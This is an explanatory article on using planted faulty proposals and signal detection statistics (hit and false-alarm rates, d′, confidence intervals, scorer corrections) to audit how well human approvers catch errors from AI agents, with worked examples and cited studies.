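# Signal detection metrics and sample sizes for catch-trial audits of human approvers

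## What does a catch-trial audit of approvers measure?

AI agents are programs that carry out work in many steps, such as repairing a server or changing code, with little direction from a person. Many organisations let an agent propose an action but require a person, the approver, to accept or reject it before it takes effect. A catch-trial audit tests how well approvers catch faulty proposals and whether they start to catch fewer. An auditor plants probes, which are proposals known to be faulty, among the approver's usual reviews and records how many the approver rejects.

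Approval records alone are a poor guide to whether an approver catches faulty proposals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Careful and careless approvers can have the same approval rate. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 proposals are faulty. An approver who reads everything and rejects exactly those 30 has approved 97%. An approver who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random has also approved 97%, but would stop only about one fault and let about 29 through.

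### Four outcomes and two rates

To tell these two people apart, an auditor has to compare each decision with whether the proposal was actually faulty. A proposal is either faulty or sound, and the approver either rejects or approves it, so there are four possible outcomes. Their usual names come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty that radar researchers and psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century. Here the signal is a fault, and the approver reports it by rejecting the proposal.

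| | Approver rejects | Approver approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty proposal** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound proposal** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" is confusing in this setting because it refers to a sound proposal that the approver *approves*. In signal detection theory, the observer is rejecting the idea that a signal is present.

Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty proposals that the approver rejects (hits divided by hits plus misses). The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound proposals that the approver rejects (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections). Because each rate is conditional on whether the proposal is faulty or sound, neither changes when the agent produces more faults unless the approver also behaves differently.

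In an invented example, eight engineers each review 100 fixes a week from an AI operations agent, which keeps servers and services running. Of each engineer's 100 fixes, 2 are probes and about 1 of the others is faulty, so the fault rate (the share of all proposals in the queue that are faulty, including probes) is about 3%. Each engineer rejects 80% of faulty proposals and 5% of sound ones, so H is 80% and F is 5%. The team wants its audit to detect a fall in H from 80% to 60%.

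Over 20 weeks, one of these engineers would review 2,000 proposals, 60 of them faulty. The table below gives the expected counts, all calculated from the invented figures, next to those of two approvers who do not read the proposals.

| Approver | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | H | F | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in the invented team | 48 | 12 | 97 | 1,843 | 80% | 5% | 94.6% |
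| Approves everything | 0 | 60 | 0 | 1,940 | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Rejects everything | 60 | 0 | 1,940 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3% |

The last column shows that accuracy is an unsuitable measure, because faults are so rare that a person who approves everything is right more often than the engineer who catches four faults in five. The share of rejections that are justified is not much better as a measure. Only 48 of the engineer's 145 rejections, about a third, are of faulty proposals, and that share would drop further if the agent improved, even if the engineer did not change.

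### Why ordinary logs do not give the hit rate

Most systems that ask for approval also log the answers, so it is natural to ask whether an organisation could skip the probes and read H from the log. It could not. In a queue without probes the share of proposals that an approver rejects is a mixture of the two rates:

rejection rate = (fault rate × H) + (1 − fault rate) × F

In this invented example, about 1% of the proposals in the queue are faulty, and the approver rejects 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The overall rejection rate is therefore 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0575, or 5.75%. The log shows this total but not how it divides into hits and false alarms, because nobody knows which proposals were faulty.

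This one equation has three unknowns (the fault rate, H and F). Even an auditor who knew that the fault rate was exactly 1% would learn almost nothing about H from the rejection rate. An approver with an H of 100% and an F of 4.8% would reject about 5.75% of items, and so would an approver with an H of zero and an F of 5.8%. A difference of one percentage point in F is therefore enough to offset the full range of possible hit rates.

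Changes in the rejection rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If the invented engineer's H fell from 80% to 60%, the rejection rate would go from 5.75% to 5.55%, which is one fewer rejection per 500 proposals, or every five weeks. A rise in F from 5% to 5.2% would cancel that drop. If the agent improved and the fault rate halved to 0.5% while the engineer stayed just as vigilant, the rejection rate would fall to about 5.4%, a larger drop than the one caused by the engineer's lower H. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking whether approvers disagree with the agent less often over time, as a possible sign of growing acquiescence rather than of a better agent. The formula shows that the disagreement rate cannot distinguish between those two explanations without some outside knowledge of the faults.

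Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking logs for review times that shrink while approval rates stay constant, and for approvers who stop asking for further information. These signs are easy to collect and probably worth having, but they reflect effort, and a diligent approver can still miss a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, found that some participants ran tests and inspected outputs, and so would have looked diligent in an activity log, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Participants' confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at detecting defects varied a good deal.

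A more direct remedy is to have a second person review past decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such retrospective audits, and they work in principle, but they require a lot of reading. At the invented rates, 1,000 unseeded proposals contain 10 faults, of which the engineer rejects 8 and approves 2. Those 2 misses are among roughly 940 approvals, so the second reviewer would have to read about 470 approvals for each miss, and would have to be better at spotting faults than the engineer. Waiting for incidents takes less work, but it reveals only the misses that do visible damage, and only after the damage is done.

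### What probes and clean controls add

The auditor knows that a probe is faulty before the approver sees it, so a rejection is a hit and an approval is a miss. The estimate of H is the number of probes rejected divided by the number shown. Over 20 weeks, an engineer in the invented team would see 40 probes and, on average, reject 32 of them. The about 20 faults that the agent produced by itself in that time would remain unidentified, but the auditor does not need them to estimate H.

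A probe has to contain a fault that competent reviewers would agree on, since a debatable fault leaves the auditor as uncertain as before. The system also has to stop an approved probe from taking effect. Most importantly, applying the results to the agent's own faults assumes that approvers treat probes and those faults alike, which the rejection count cannot confirm.

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors of this kind canaries, and describe missed ones as "direct evidence of degraded judgement" that could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. That seems right over a run of probes, but it is too strong for a single miss, because an engineer in the invented team whose vigilance hasn't changed still misses one probe in five. With two probes a week, that engineer will miss at least one in 36% of weeks (1 − 0.8 × 0.8, if the two results are independent). A rule that sent people for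 retraining after any missed probe would therefore select about three of the eight engineers in an average week, even if nobody's vigilance had declined.

An audit that uses only probes would also give the top score to an approver who rejects everything, because that person has a perfect hit rate, H. Similarly, an approver who suspects a test may become a little more willing to reject any item, faulty or not, which raises H without making the approver better at telling good items from bad. The audit therefore needs to measure F as well.

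The ordinary queue does give a rough idea of F, because nearly everything in it is sound. At a fault rate of 1%, as shown above, F has to lie between 4.8% and 5.8%. But that range depends on the fault rate, which is a guess. If 5% of the agent's proposals were faulty and H were still 80%, the same rejection rate of 5.75% would imply an F of only 1.8%, meaning the approver wrongly rejected about one sound fix in 55 rather than one in 20.

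A clean control is a proposal that someone other than the approver has verified as sound, so rejecting it is certainly a false alarm. The auditor doesn't need to invent clean controls, but can take proposals from the agent's own output and have them checked. The auditor should choose which proposals to check without regard to what the approver decided. Checking only rejected proposals would show how many of those rejections were wrong, which is a different quantity from F.

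### Earlier uses of planted faults

The best-known version of the method is in airport security. Real bombs and guns hardly ever pass through a checkpoint, so X-ray screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether they can spot one. The standard solution is threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. In an early test plan, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, asked whether the technique could effectively monitor individual screeners. Managing the tests was difficult from early on. *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) criticised the agency for giving too little instruction on running the program and for leaving its restricted passwords without controls. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022)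 explains that the performance measure is the hit rate. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

Software engineers used a similar method for a different purpose in the 1970s. They planted faults in a program before testing it to judge how good the tests were. If the testers found 40 of 50 planted faults, the engineers inferred that the tests had probably also found about four fifths of the program's own faults. Similarly, US regulators require clinical laboratories to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients.

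In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite the airport and laboratory tests as precedents for AI companies. They propose that the companies disclose what share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents their staff override, at least for decisions reserved for people. Automated monitors of AI agents have already been tested with seeded failures, but Pistillo and colleagues write that no one has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors.

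### Oversight as signal detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the theoretical case for applying these measures to AI. They argue that human oversight can reduce an AI system's risks only if people reliably detect its errors, and that signal detection theory is a good framework for studying what helps or hinders them. Its main advantage is that it separates sensitivity (how well a person tells faulty outputs from sound ones, written d′) from response bias (the person's general leaning towards approving or rejecting, written c). One overseer may have trouble seeing errors and another may be reluctant to object, so both could miss the same number but would presumably need different remedies.

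Langer and colleagues extend the argument from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses, because without one there is no fact about which outputs are errors. Approvers of software fixes face a milder version of this problem. A fix that crashes a server is faulty on any standard, whereas one that works but makes the next repair harder is faulty only on some. An approver who lets the second kind through has missed something only if the organisation had decided beforehand that it counts as a fault.

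Error detection is also only part of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish it from handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and from synergy, in which person and system together do better than either alone. A catch-trial audit measures only error detection, specifically whether the approver rejects the faulty proposal. They add that the value of detecting an error depends on the interventions available afterwards. If the agent can resubmit a rejected fix to other engineers until one accepts it, a hit rate of 80% for each engineer overstates the protection the team provides.

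## How precisely do a few probes fix the hit and false-alarm rates?

An engineer who rejects 18 of 20 probes has an observed hit rate of 90%. But the auditor wants to know H, the share the engineer would reject over a very long run of similar probes, and 20 probes give only a rough estimate of it. Each probe is like a toss of a weighted coin, so the binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible score. In the invented team, where H is 80%, an engineer's most likely score out of 20 is 16, but the same engineer has a 21% chance of scoring 18 or more and a 20% chance of scoring 14 or fewer, with no change in vigilance.

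The standard deviation of the observed rate measures this scatter:

standard deviation = √(H × (1 − H) / n)

Here n is the number of probes. With an H of 80% and 20 probes, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many probes. The formula assumes that the engineer has the same chance of catching each probe and that one result doesn't affect another. Twenty copies of one mistake would break the second assumption. An engineer who doesn't know that mistake would probably miss all 20, so the auditor would learn about only one kind of fault.

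### Three ways to calculate the interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range that should include the true rate in 95% of repeated audits. A method's coverage is the share of audits in which its interval actually includes the true rate. The three common methods differ a good deal in coverage when there are few probes.

The simple method, also called the Wald interval, takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated from the observed rate. For 18 catches in 20 probes, this gives 76.9% to 103.1%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, calls a method inferior if it produces limits that the rate cannot take. A perfect score gives a worse result, because the calculated standard deviation is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. An approver with an H of 90% has a 12% chance of catching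 all 20, in which case the simple interval excludes the true rate.

The simple interval also has problems at less extreme rates. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its coverage for a true rate of 20% in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, and by symmetry their results also apply to an H of 80%. Coverage was 94.6% with 30 trials but only 92.8% with 98, so adding probes can make the interval less reliable. Most introductory textbooks still teach it, as Kahouadji (2025) points out in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*.

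The Wilson method tries out each possible value of H and keeps those for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard deviations. The difference is that it calculates the standard deviation from the H on trial, not from the observed score. With x probes caught out of n, an observed rate p = x/n and z = 1.96, the result is:

centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z × √(n × p × (1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

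For 18 out of 20, the centre is 19.92 / 23.84 = 83.6% and the half-width is 13.7 points, so the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. It extends further below 90% than above it, as it should, because there is more room for error below.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is called exact because it is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the H that gives a 2.5% chance of scoring 18 or more, and its upper limit is the H that gives a 2.5% chance of scoring 18 or less. Its coverage is usually above 95%, because scores are whole numbers and the method is designed to keep coverage from falling below 95%.

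In *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, Agresti and Coull (1998) compared the three by averaging their coverage over all true rates from 0% to 100%. The last column below gives their results for 15 trials, and the intervals come from the formulas above.

| Method | 18 of 20 caught | 20 of 20 caught | Average coverage, 15 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (Wald) | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% | 81.9% |
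| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% | 95.3% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% | 98.0% |

The Wilson interval seems the best default for an audit of this size. Brown and colleagues recommend it, or a similar Bayesian interval, for 40 trials or fewer, and call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless someone needs guaranteed coverage. Wilson's coverage can be poor when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. Agresti and Coull found that it drops to 83.5% with 10 trials and a true rate of 98.2%. For people who want to keep the simple formula, they suggest first adding two hits and two misses to the counts. Kahouadji checked this adjustment for samples of up to 1,000 and rates it above both the simple and the Wilson interval at the 95% level.

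The next table shows how slowly the Wilson interval narrows. It also gives the number of weeks that one engineer in the invented team would need at two probes a week.

| Probes | Weeks | Interval if 80% are caught | Width in points | Interval if 90% are caught | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 49% to 94% | 45 | 60% to 98% | 39 |
| 20 | 10 | 58% to 92% | 34 | 70% to 97% | 27 |
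| 50 | 25 | 67% to 89% | 22 | 79% to 96% | 17 |
| 100 | 50 | 71% to 87% | 16 | 83% to 94% | 12 |
| 200 | 100 | 74% to 85% | 11 | 85% to 93% | 8 |

After ten weeks, an engineer who has caught 16 of 20 probes could still have a true H of 60%, the level the hypothetical team wants to detect. Showing that H has fallen between two periods takes even more probes, because each period's estimate has its own error. Pooling all eight engineers yields 200 probes in 12.5 weeks, but the interval then describes the team's average, which could be 80% with four engineers at 100% and four at 60%.

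### What a perfect score proves

If an approver catches every probe, the calculation becomes simple enough to do by hand. The chance of catching n independent probes in a row is H multiplied by itself n times, or Hⁿ. An approver with an H of 90% would catch 28 out of 28 with a probability of 0.90²⁸ = 5.2%, and 29 out of 29 with a probability of 0.90²⁹ = 4.7%. Anyone with a lower H would be even less likely to do it. A score of 29 out of 29 therefore supports an H of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives 59 probes for an H of at least 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% while 0.95⁵⁸ is still 5.1%. In general:

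n = ln(0.05) / ln(H), rounded up

The "rule of three" is an approximation to this formula. When the miss rate, m = 1 − H, is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so n × m ≈ 3. After n probes without a miss, the miss rate is therefore at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. This gives 5.1% for 59 probes, where the exact limit is 4.95%, and 30% for 10 probes, where the exact limit is 26%, so the rule slightly overstates the limit for short runs. The rule is also one-sided: the whole 5% risk of error is that of overrating the approver. Agresti and Coull give about 3.69/n as the equivalent for a two-sided interval, which is why the two-sided exact lower limit on the hit rate for 29 out of 29 is 88% and not 90%.

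Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects they haven't seen. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, take the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the true rate is below 31% with 90% confidence. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. An auditor would make the same mistake by calling an approver infallible after 20 catches out of 20, when the result supports only an H of at least 86%.

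Engineers who test inspectors use similar numbers. NASA requires 29 flawed specimens in one of its standard tests of whether an inspection method and inspector can find flaws. According to AFGROW, a software project for predicting crack growth in aircraft, the inspector in this kind of test sees only cracks of the size being tested. That restriction matters for probes too, because a perfect score on 29 obvious faults supports an H of at least 90% for obvious faults but implies little about subtle ones.

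A perfect score is a harsh pass mark, because an approver whose true H is 95% has only a 23% chance of catching 29 probes in a row. Allowing one miss raises the number of probes needed for the same claim to 46. The auditor also has to fix the number in advance, because planting probes until someone catches 29 in a row will eventually produce that run from almost anyone, including an engineer with an H of 80%.

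### Estimating F

The same intervals apply to the false-alarm rate, with clean controls in place of probes. Suppose an engineer in the invented team rejects 2 of 40 clean controls. The observed F is 5%, and the Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. The simple interval starts below zero. With 10 rejections out of 200, the Wilson interval narrows to between 2.7% and 9.0%.

Verifying 200 proposals is a lot of work, and an auditor may be tempted to treat unverified production proposals as if they were all sound. That means using the overall rejection rate as F, and the earlier formula for that rate, rearranged, shows by how much the result is too high:

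apparent F = F + fault rate × (H − F)

The fault rate here is that of the unverified proposals. At the invented 1%, the rejection rate is 5.75%, so the bias is 0.75 percentage points. That is much smaller than the sampling error from 40 clean controls, so the shortcut is quite reasonable if the auditor has good grounds for believing that faults are rare. If 5% of the proposals were faulty, the apparent F would be 8.75%, and more data would not bring it down to the true 5%. The bias also depends on H. At that fault rate, if H fell to 60%, the apparent F would drop to 7.75%, and the engineer would seem to have become more accurate on sound proposals when they had only become worse at catching faults.

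Clean controls can mislead if they are easier to judge than the rest of the queue. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of industrial vibration alarms, reports that reviewers had a false-positive rate of 57.9% in a blind test on the hardest cases, and assumes 5% to 10% for groups of recordings with clear signatures. An auditor who picks only proposals that are quick to verify would probably underestimate F. A random sample from the queue avoids this if the auditor keeps the difficult proposals.

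### What counts as a hit

So far every response has been a plain rejection or approval. Real approvers also ask questions, edit proposals and reject them for mistaken reasons, so the auditor needs a rule for each of these responses before the first probe goes out.

A rejection for the wrong reason still stops the fault, at least until the agent resubmits the proposal with the fault intact. It should count as a hit in H, because F counts every rejection of a sound proposal, whatever the reason. But some of these hits are accidental. If an engineer rejects proposals with unnoticed faults at the same rate as sound ones, and H is 80%, about 1 in 80 hits is accidental when F is 5%, and about 13 in 80 when F is 40%. Reporting the share of probes rejected for the right reason alongside H would show how common these accidents are.

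*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used such a measure on five language models that checked another system's recommendations. The models rejected over 99% of the faulty ones, but some also rejected many correct ones, up to 98% for one model under the least favourable conditions. Of the hits, 98.1% named the requirement that the recommendation violated, which suggests that the high hit rate was not just the result of a tendency to reject. The study had no human reviewers on these items, so it is better evidence for the scoring method than for how people would perform.

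A request for more information is best scored by the approver's final decision. If some requests never lead to a decision, the auditor can report H with those requests counted first as misses and then as hits. With 14 of 20 probes rejected, 3 approved and 3 left at a question, H is 70% if the questions count as misses and 85% if they count as hits. The same rule has to apply to clean controls. Otherwise, an approver who questioned everything could score hits without risking a false alarm.

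Partial edits are harder to score. An edit that removes the planted fault counts as a hit, as a rejection would, and one that corrects a spelling mistake but leaves the fault in place is a miss. An unnecessary edit to a clean control is less clear. Counting it as a false alarm is consistent, but this treats a harmless rewording like a blocked repair, so it may be better to count only edits that change what the proposal does.

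An approver may also reject a probe because of a real fault that the auditor never planted. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 design documents and had AI reviewers look for them. On average, a single reviewer's report contained about 18 findings that matched no planted defect, and some of these may have been real faults. The auditor should count a rejection for a real but unplanted fault as a hit, and repair the probe before using it again.

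### Correcting for an imperfect scorer

A log records rejections without error, but someone has to read the approver's comments to decide whether the reason was right. Whether that scorer is a person or a language model, it will make mistakes. Let s be the share of true right-reason rejections that the scorer credits, and f the share of all other responses that it credits by mistake. If R is the true right-reason rate, the observed rate is a mixture:

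observed rate = s × R + f × (1 − R)

Solving for R gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

R = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a scorer credits 74 of 100 probes, with s = 90% and f = 10%. The corrected rate is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 80%. If the true rate then fell to 60%, the scorer would credit 58%. The observed rate would fall by 16 points instead of 20, so an uncorrected audit would understate the decline. A change in the scorer, such as a new version of the language model, could also produce an apparent decline when the approver hasn't changed.

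The correction removes bias but makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the 95% margin of error grows from about ±9 points to ±11, even if the auditor knows s and f exactly. If the auditor has estimated each of them from 50 responses with known answers, the margin is about ±14, using the variance formula in Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. That figure is only a guide, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes as performing poorly. The correction can also return an impossible rate, such as 106% if the same scorer credited 19 of 20 probes. This may be due to chance or a sign that s and f are wrong.

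Uncertainty in the hit and false-alarm rates matters most when the rate being corrected is low. Edwards and colleagues applied the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Much of that uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's false positives included only 32 uninfected people. An auditor correcting a rate of around 5% would face the same problem.

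Farrag measured s and f by giving the AI judges 3,384 planted findings, of which they recognised 3,362, and 2,256 sham defects, of which they wrongly credited 26. With errors that small, the correction hardly matters. But the correction assumes that judges do as well on reviewers' own findings as on constructed ones, and Farrag had no independent human labels to test this. For an audit of approvers, it seems safer to keep the plain rejection rate as the main measure of H and have a second person score a sample of the written reasons.

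## How are sensitivity and response bias estimated?

Suppose that one engineer in the invented team rejects 80% of faulty proposals and 5% of sound ones, while a colleague rejects 90% and 15%. The colleague catches more faults but also blocks sound proposals at three times the rate, so the rates alone do not show who is better at telling faulty proposals from sound ones. Signal detection theory uses a model of how an approver decides to convert each pair of rates into measures of sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c).

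### From evidence to a decision

In the model, a single number, x, represents how faulty a proposal seems to an approver, given everything the approver notices about it. An unfamiliar command might raise x and a clear explanation might lower it. Nobody can observe x directly, but some decisions rest on a visible number. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when a child scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The score is the evidence, corresponding to x, and 10 is the threshold.

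Sound proposals produce different values of x because some look odd and the approver's attention varies. The equal-variance Gaussian model assumes that x follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for sound proposals and another normal curve, equally wide but further to the right, for faulty ones. The units are arbitrary, so the sound curve can have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the faulty curve is then d′. Because the curves overlap, some sound proposals look worse than some faulty ones, so the approver will make mistakes wherever the threshold lies.

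The approver rejects a proposal when x is above a threshold, t. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the sound curve to the right of t, and the hit rate, H, is the share of the faulty curve to the right of t. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both rates.

Working back from the rates to the curves requires the function z(p), which gives the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645. Since a share F of the sound curve lies above t, z(F) = −t. The faulty curve has its centre d′ further to the right, so z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the threshold:

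d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For the invented engineer, d′ is 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49, so the two means are about two and a half standard deviations apart. The colleague's d′ is 1.282 + 1.036 = 2.32. The colleague has a higher hit rate but is slightly worse at telling faulty proposals from sound ones. An approver who rejects both kinds at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

Response bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two means, d′/2, where the curves cross. So c = t − d′/2, and replacing t and d′ with the expressions above gives:

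c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The engineer's threshold is 1.645 and the midpoint is 1.243, so c is 0.40, a bias towards approval. The colleague's c is −0.12, a slight bias towards rejection.

An older measure of bias, β, is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, meaning the height of the faulty curve there divided by the height of the sound curve. Those heights are proportional to exp(−(t − d′)²/2) and exp(−t²/2), and dividing one by the other gives:

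β = exp(d′t − d′²/2) = exp(d′ × c)

The engineer's β is 2.7, which means that evidence just strong enough to make the engineer reject a proposal is 2.7 times as likely to appear when the proposal is faulty as when it is sound. This ratio does not account for how rare faults are. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many researchers now recommend c, partly because β changes with sensitivity. If the engineer's d′ fell to 1.5 and c stayed at 0.40, β would drop to 1.8.

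The next table shows what happens to an approver whose d′ stays at 2.49 while the threshold moves.

| F | H | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 1.08 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 95% | −0.40 | 0.37 |

Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. All four rows lie on the same curve, although an auditor who saw only the hit rates would think the approvers differed greatly in ability. Radiologists once had this problem. In 1949 the president of their North American society reported that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and researchers later traced part of the disagreement to differences in response bias.

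How much bias is too much depends on how bad each kind of error is for the organisation, so the right target for c may not be zero. In the invented queue, 3% of proposals are faulty, so sound ones outnumber them by about 32 to 1. An approver who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, would need a β of 32. With a d′ of 2.49, that approver would reject only 44% of faulty proposals and 0.4% of sound ones. The engineer's much lower threshold makes sense if letting a fault through is about 12 times as bad as blocking a sound fix.

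### Perfect scores and small samples

The formula for d′ gives no finite value if an approver catches every probe, because z(100%) is infinite, or rejects no clean controls, because z(0%) is minus infinity. With 20 probes and 40 clean controls, an engineer in the invented team has a 1% chance of catching every probe and a 13% chance of rejecting no clean controls.

The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials:

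corrected H = (hits + 0.5) / (probes + 1)

corrected F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (clean controls + 1)

The auditor applies the correction to every approver, not just those with extreme scores. An engineer who catches 8 of 10 probes and rejects 2 of 40 clean controls gets a corrected H of 77.3% and a corrected F of 6.1%. The resulting d′ is 2.29, compared with 2.49 from the raw rates.

The corrected rate still depends on the number of probes. A score of 10 out of 10 becomes 95.5%, and 20 out of 20 becomes 97.6%. If F is 5% in both cases, d′ is 3.34 with 10 probes and 3.63 with 20. An auditor who compared five weeks of probes with the next ten would see an apparent improvement in someone who had not missed a probe in either period.

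Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear correction with the 1/(2N) rule, which changes only rates of 0% or 100%, by half a trial. He simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of sensitivity, threshold and number of trials. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, and its average estimate was always below the true d′. With a true d′ of 3, an F of 5% and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 with the log-linear correction and 3.12 with the 1/(2N) rule.

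Extreme thresholds caused much larger errors. When the true d′ was 1 and F was 95%, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56 with 100 trials. Because the model is symmetrical, the same error arises for an approver who approves nearly everything, catching 5% of faults and rejecting 0.4% of sound proposals. Few approvers reject 95% of sound proposals, but an audit may well include one who approves nearly everything, and d′ is a poor measure of that approver's sensitivity.

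Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, obtained most of his results by listing every possible combination of hits and false alarms and calculating each one's probability, rather than by simulation. Using the same half-trial replacement for extreme scores, he found that the average estimate could be above or below the true d′. For a true d′ of 2.5 and an unbiased observer, the average estimate was 2.39 with 8 trials of each kind, 2.62 with 32 and 2.53 with 128. Discarding perfect and zero scores instead of adjusting them lowered the 8-trial average to 1.91.

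These errors can make equally able people appear to differ. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments comparing two groups with the same true sensitivity, one with 20 trials of each kind and the other with 80. A standard test found significantly higher sensitivity in the group with fewer trials 8.8% of the time, instead of the expected 2.5%. An auditor comparing d′ between periods should therefore use the same number of probes and the same number of clean controls in each period.

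### The standard error of d′

The usual formula for the sampling variance of d′ dates from a 1967 paper by Gourevitch and Galanter. With n probes and m clean controls, it is:

variance of d′ = H(1 − H) / (n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (m × φ(z(F))²)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Each term is the binomial variance of a rate, divided by φ² to convert it to the z scale. φ is small in the tails of the curve, so a small error in a rate near 0% or 100% becomes a large error in z. The square root of the total is the standard error.

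Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use this formula to plan tests of whether people can still find errors when an automated checker is unavailable. In their worked example, people detect 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so d′ is 1.645. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases estimates that d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Increasing the clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error to about 0.16. By the same formula, 400 faulty and 100 clean cases would reduce it only to 0.22.

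With 100 cases of each kind, the clean cases account for about three quarters of the variance of d′ because z changes faster near 5% than near 50%. The standard error of H is 5 percentage points and that of F is only 2.2, but one point of error changes z by about 0.10 for F, which is near 5%, and by only 0.025 for H, which is near 50%.

For an engineer in the invented team, 20 probes and 40 clean controls give d′ a standard error of 0.46. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.4, which is too wide to be very useful for one person. If H fell to 60% and F stayed at 5%, the true d′ would be 1.90, still well inside that interval. The standard error of c is half that of d′, because c is half the sum of the same two independent estimates. Here it is 0.23, which gives c a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.85, so the auditor could not be sure that the engineer leans towards approval.

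Even these intervals are approximate. Miller found that the variance formula was excellent for d′ values up to about 1 with more than 100 trials of each kind, but that its result could be about 10% too low at higher values. For a d′ of 2.5 and 32 trials of each kind, the formula gave a variance of 0.177, compared with an exact value of 0.214 under the half-trial replacement. Confidence intervals from the formula were quite accurate with 50 to 100 trials of each kind if the observed d′ was no higher than 2.5.

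Gan and Gan also propose a way to separate the approver's own ability from the help of an automated checker. The organisation first specifies which class of error people must catch and what information they would have if the checker failed. It then tests the same people with and without the checker on unseen cases that independent experts have judged, planting errors if natural ones are too rare.

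The comparison uses d′² because the values for two independent sources of evidence add up when the model holds. In the worked example, which uses a simulated organisation, people detect 50% of errors without the checker and 91.1% with it, at the same F of 5%. The two values of d′ are 1.645 and 2.993, so the checker adds 2.993² − 1.645² = 6.25 to d′². Testing the checker alone shows how much it could add. If people gain less than that, they may be relying on evidence that overlaps with the checker's, or deferring to it when they should not.

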